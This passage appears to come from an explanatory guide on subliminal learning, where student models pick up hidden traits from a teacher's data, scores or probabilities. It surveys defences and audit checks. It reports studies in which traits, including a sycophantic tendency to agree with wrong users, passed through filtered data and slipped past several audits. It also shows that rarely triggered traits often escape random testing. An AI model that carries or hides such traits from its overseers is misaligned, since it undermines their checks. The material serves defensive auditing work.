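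The method may not work everywhere. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, it only delayed the transfer, and final accuracy was 49% instead of 55%. Feng and colleagues found that penalties for moving away from the original model strengthened transfer. Most of their penalties applied to the weights, not the predictions, which may partly explain the conflict. But in one setting the penalty applied to predictions, and a stronger penalty still increased transfer. A team using such a penalty should therefore test how it affects transfer in its own model.

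*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more targeted defence, which limits how far the student can move in the direction of a particular trait. The team using it has to know which trait to block. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds traits the team hasn't specified and blocks them without making the student worse at its task.

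### Checking the data's origin and the trained model

Since none of these defences is dependable yet, a checkpoint for training data should cover more than the content.

| What the team checks | What it can stop | What it would still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content of the data | Harmful text and open signs of a trait | Traits carried by the choice of numbers or wording |
| Origin of the data | Output from a teacher with a known fault | Faults nobody has found in the teacher, and unrecorded sources |
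| Behaviour of the trained model | Traits that the tests bring out | Traits nobody tests for, or that need a particular prompt |

A trait can get past even a perfect keyword filter if the student model learns from the teacher model's probabilities. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) removed a company's name from everything the student had to imitate. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because closely related words carried the preference.

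To check the origin, the team needs a record of the teacher's base model and system prompt. The record should also list any AI model that scored the student's answers during training. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a scoring model can pass its traits to a student through its scores alone, but detected no transfer when the two had different base models.

The team can then test the teacher directly, but the results are an imperfect guide to what it passes on to its students. When Tang and colleagues trained a preference into a teacher using first-person instead of third-person documents, the teacher's preference was stronger, but its students acquired less of it.

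Testing the trained student is the most direct check, because it measures the result of the transfer. A high score alone doesn't prove that a trait was transferred, since fine-tuning on any data can shift a model's answers, so the team also needs a control student trained on similar data from a trusted teacher.

The test questions should also vary. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences similar to the teacher's also increased, so an unexpected preference for one bird may indicate a preference for another. Because transfer can depend on the prompt, the tests should use both the system prompts from training and those customers will use.

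Yanagisawa and colleagues saw traits appear during training and then fade. A trait that is gone by the end of training does no harm in the final model, but a team that releases an earlier saved version has to test that version.

Behaviour that depends on the situation is the hardest to catch. Madl trained teacher models to agree with users even when the users were wrong, and removed the words that mark agreement or correction from what the student models imitated. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four kinds of audit missed it. Random testing doesn't help much if the trigger is rare. If a trait appears with only one request in 1,000, a test of 300 random requests will miss it about 74% of the time.

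Feng and colleagues' results suggest a way to test a dataset with little compute before the main training. A team could train a small LoRA add-on for the intended student model on the data, compare it with a control, and hold the data back if an unwanted trait appears. This trial could be more sensitive than a test of the final model, because small add-ons acquired traits much more strongly than fully fine-tuned models did. The idea is untested, and the trial would need the same range of questions and prompts as any other test of a trained model.
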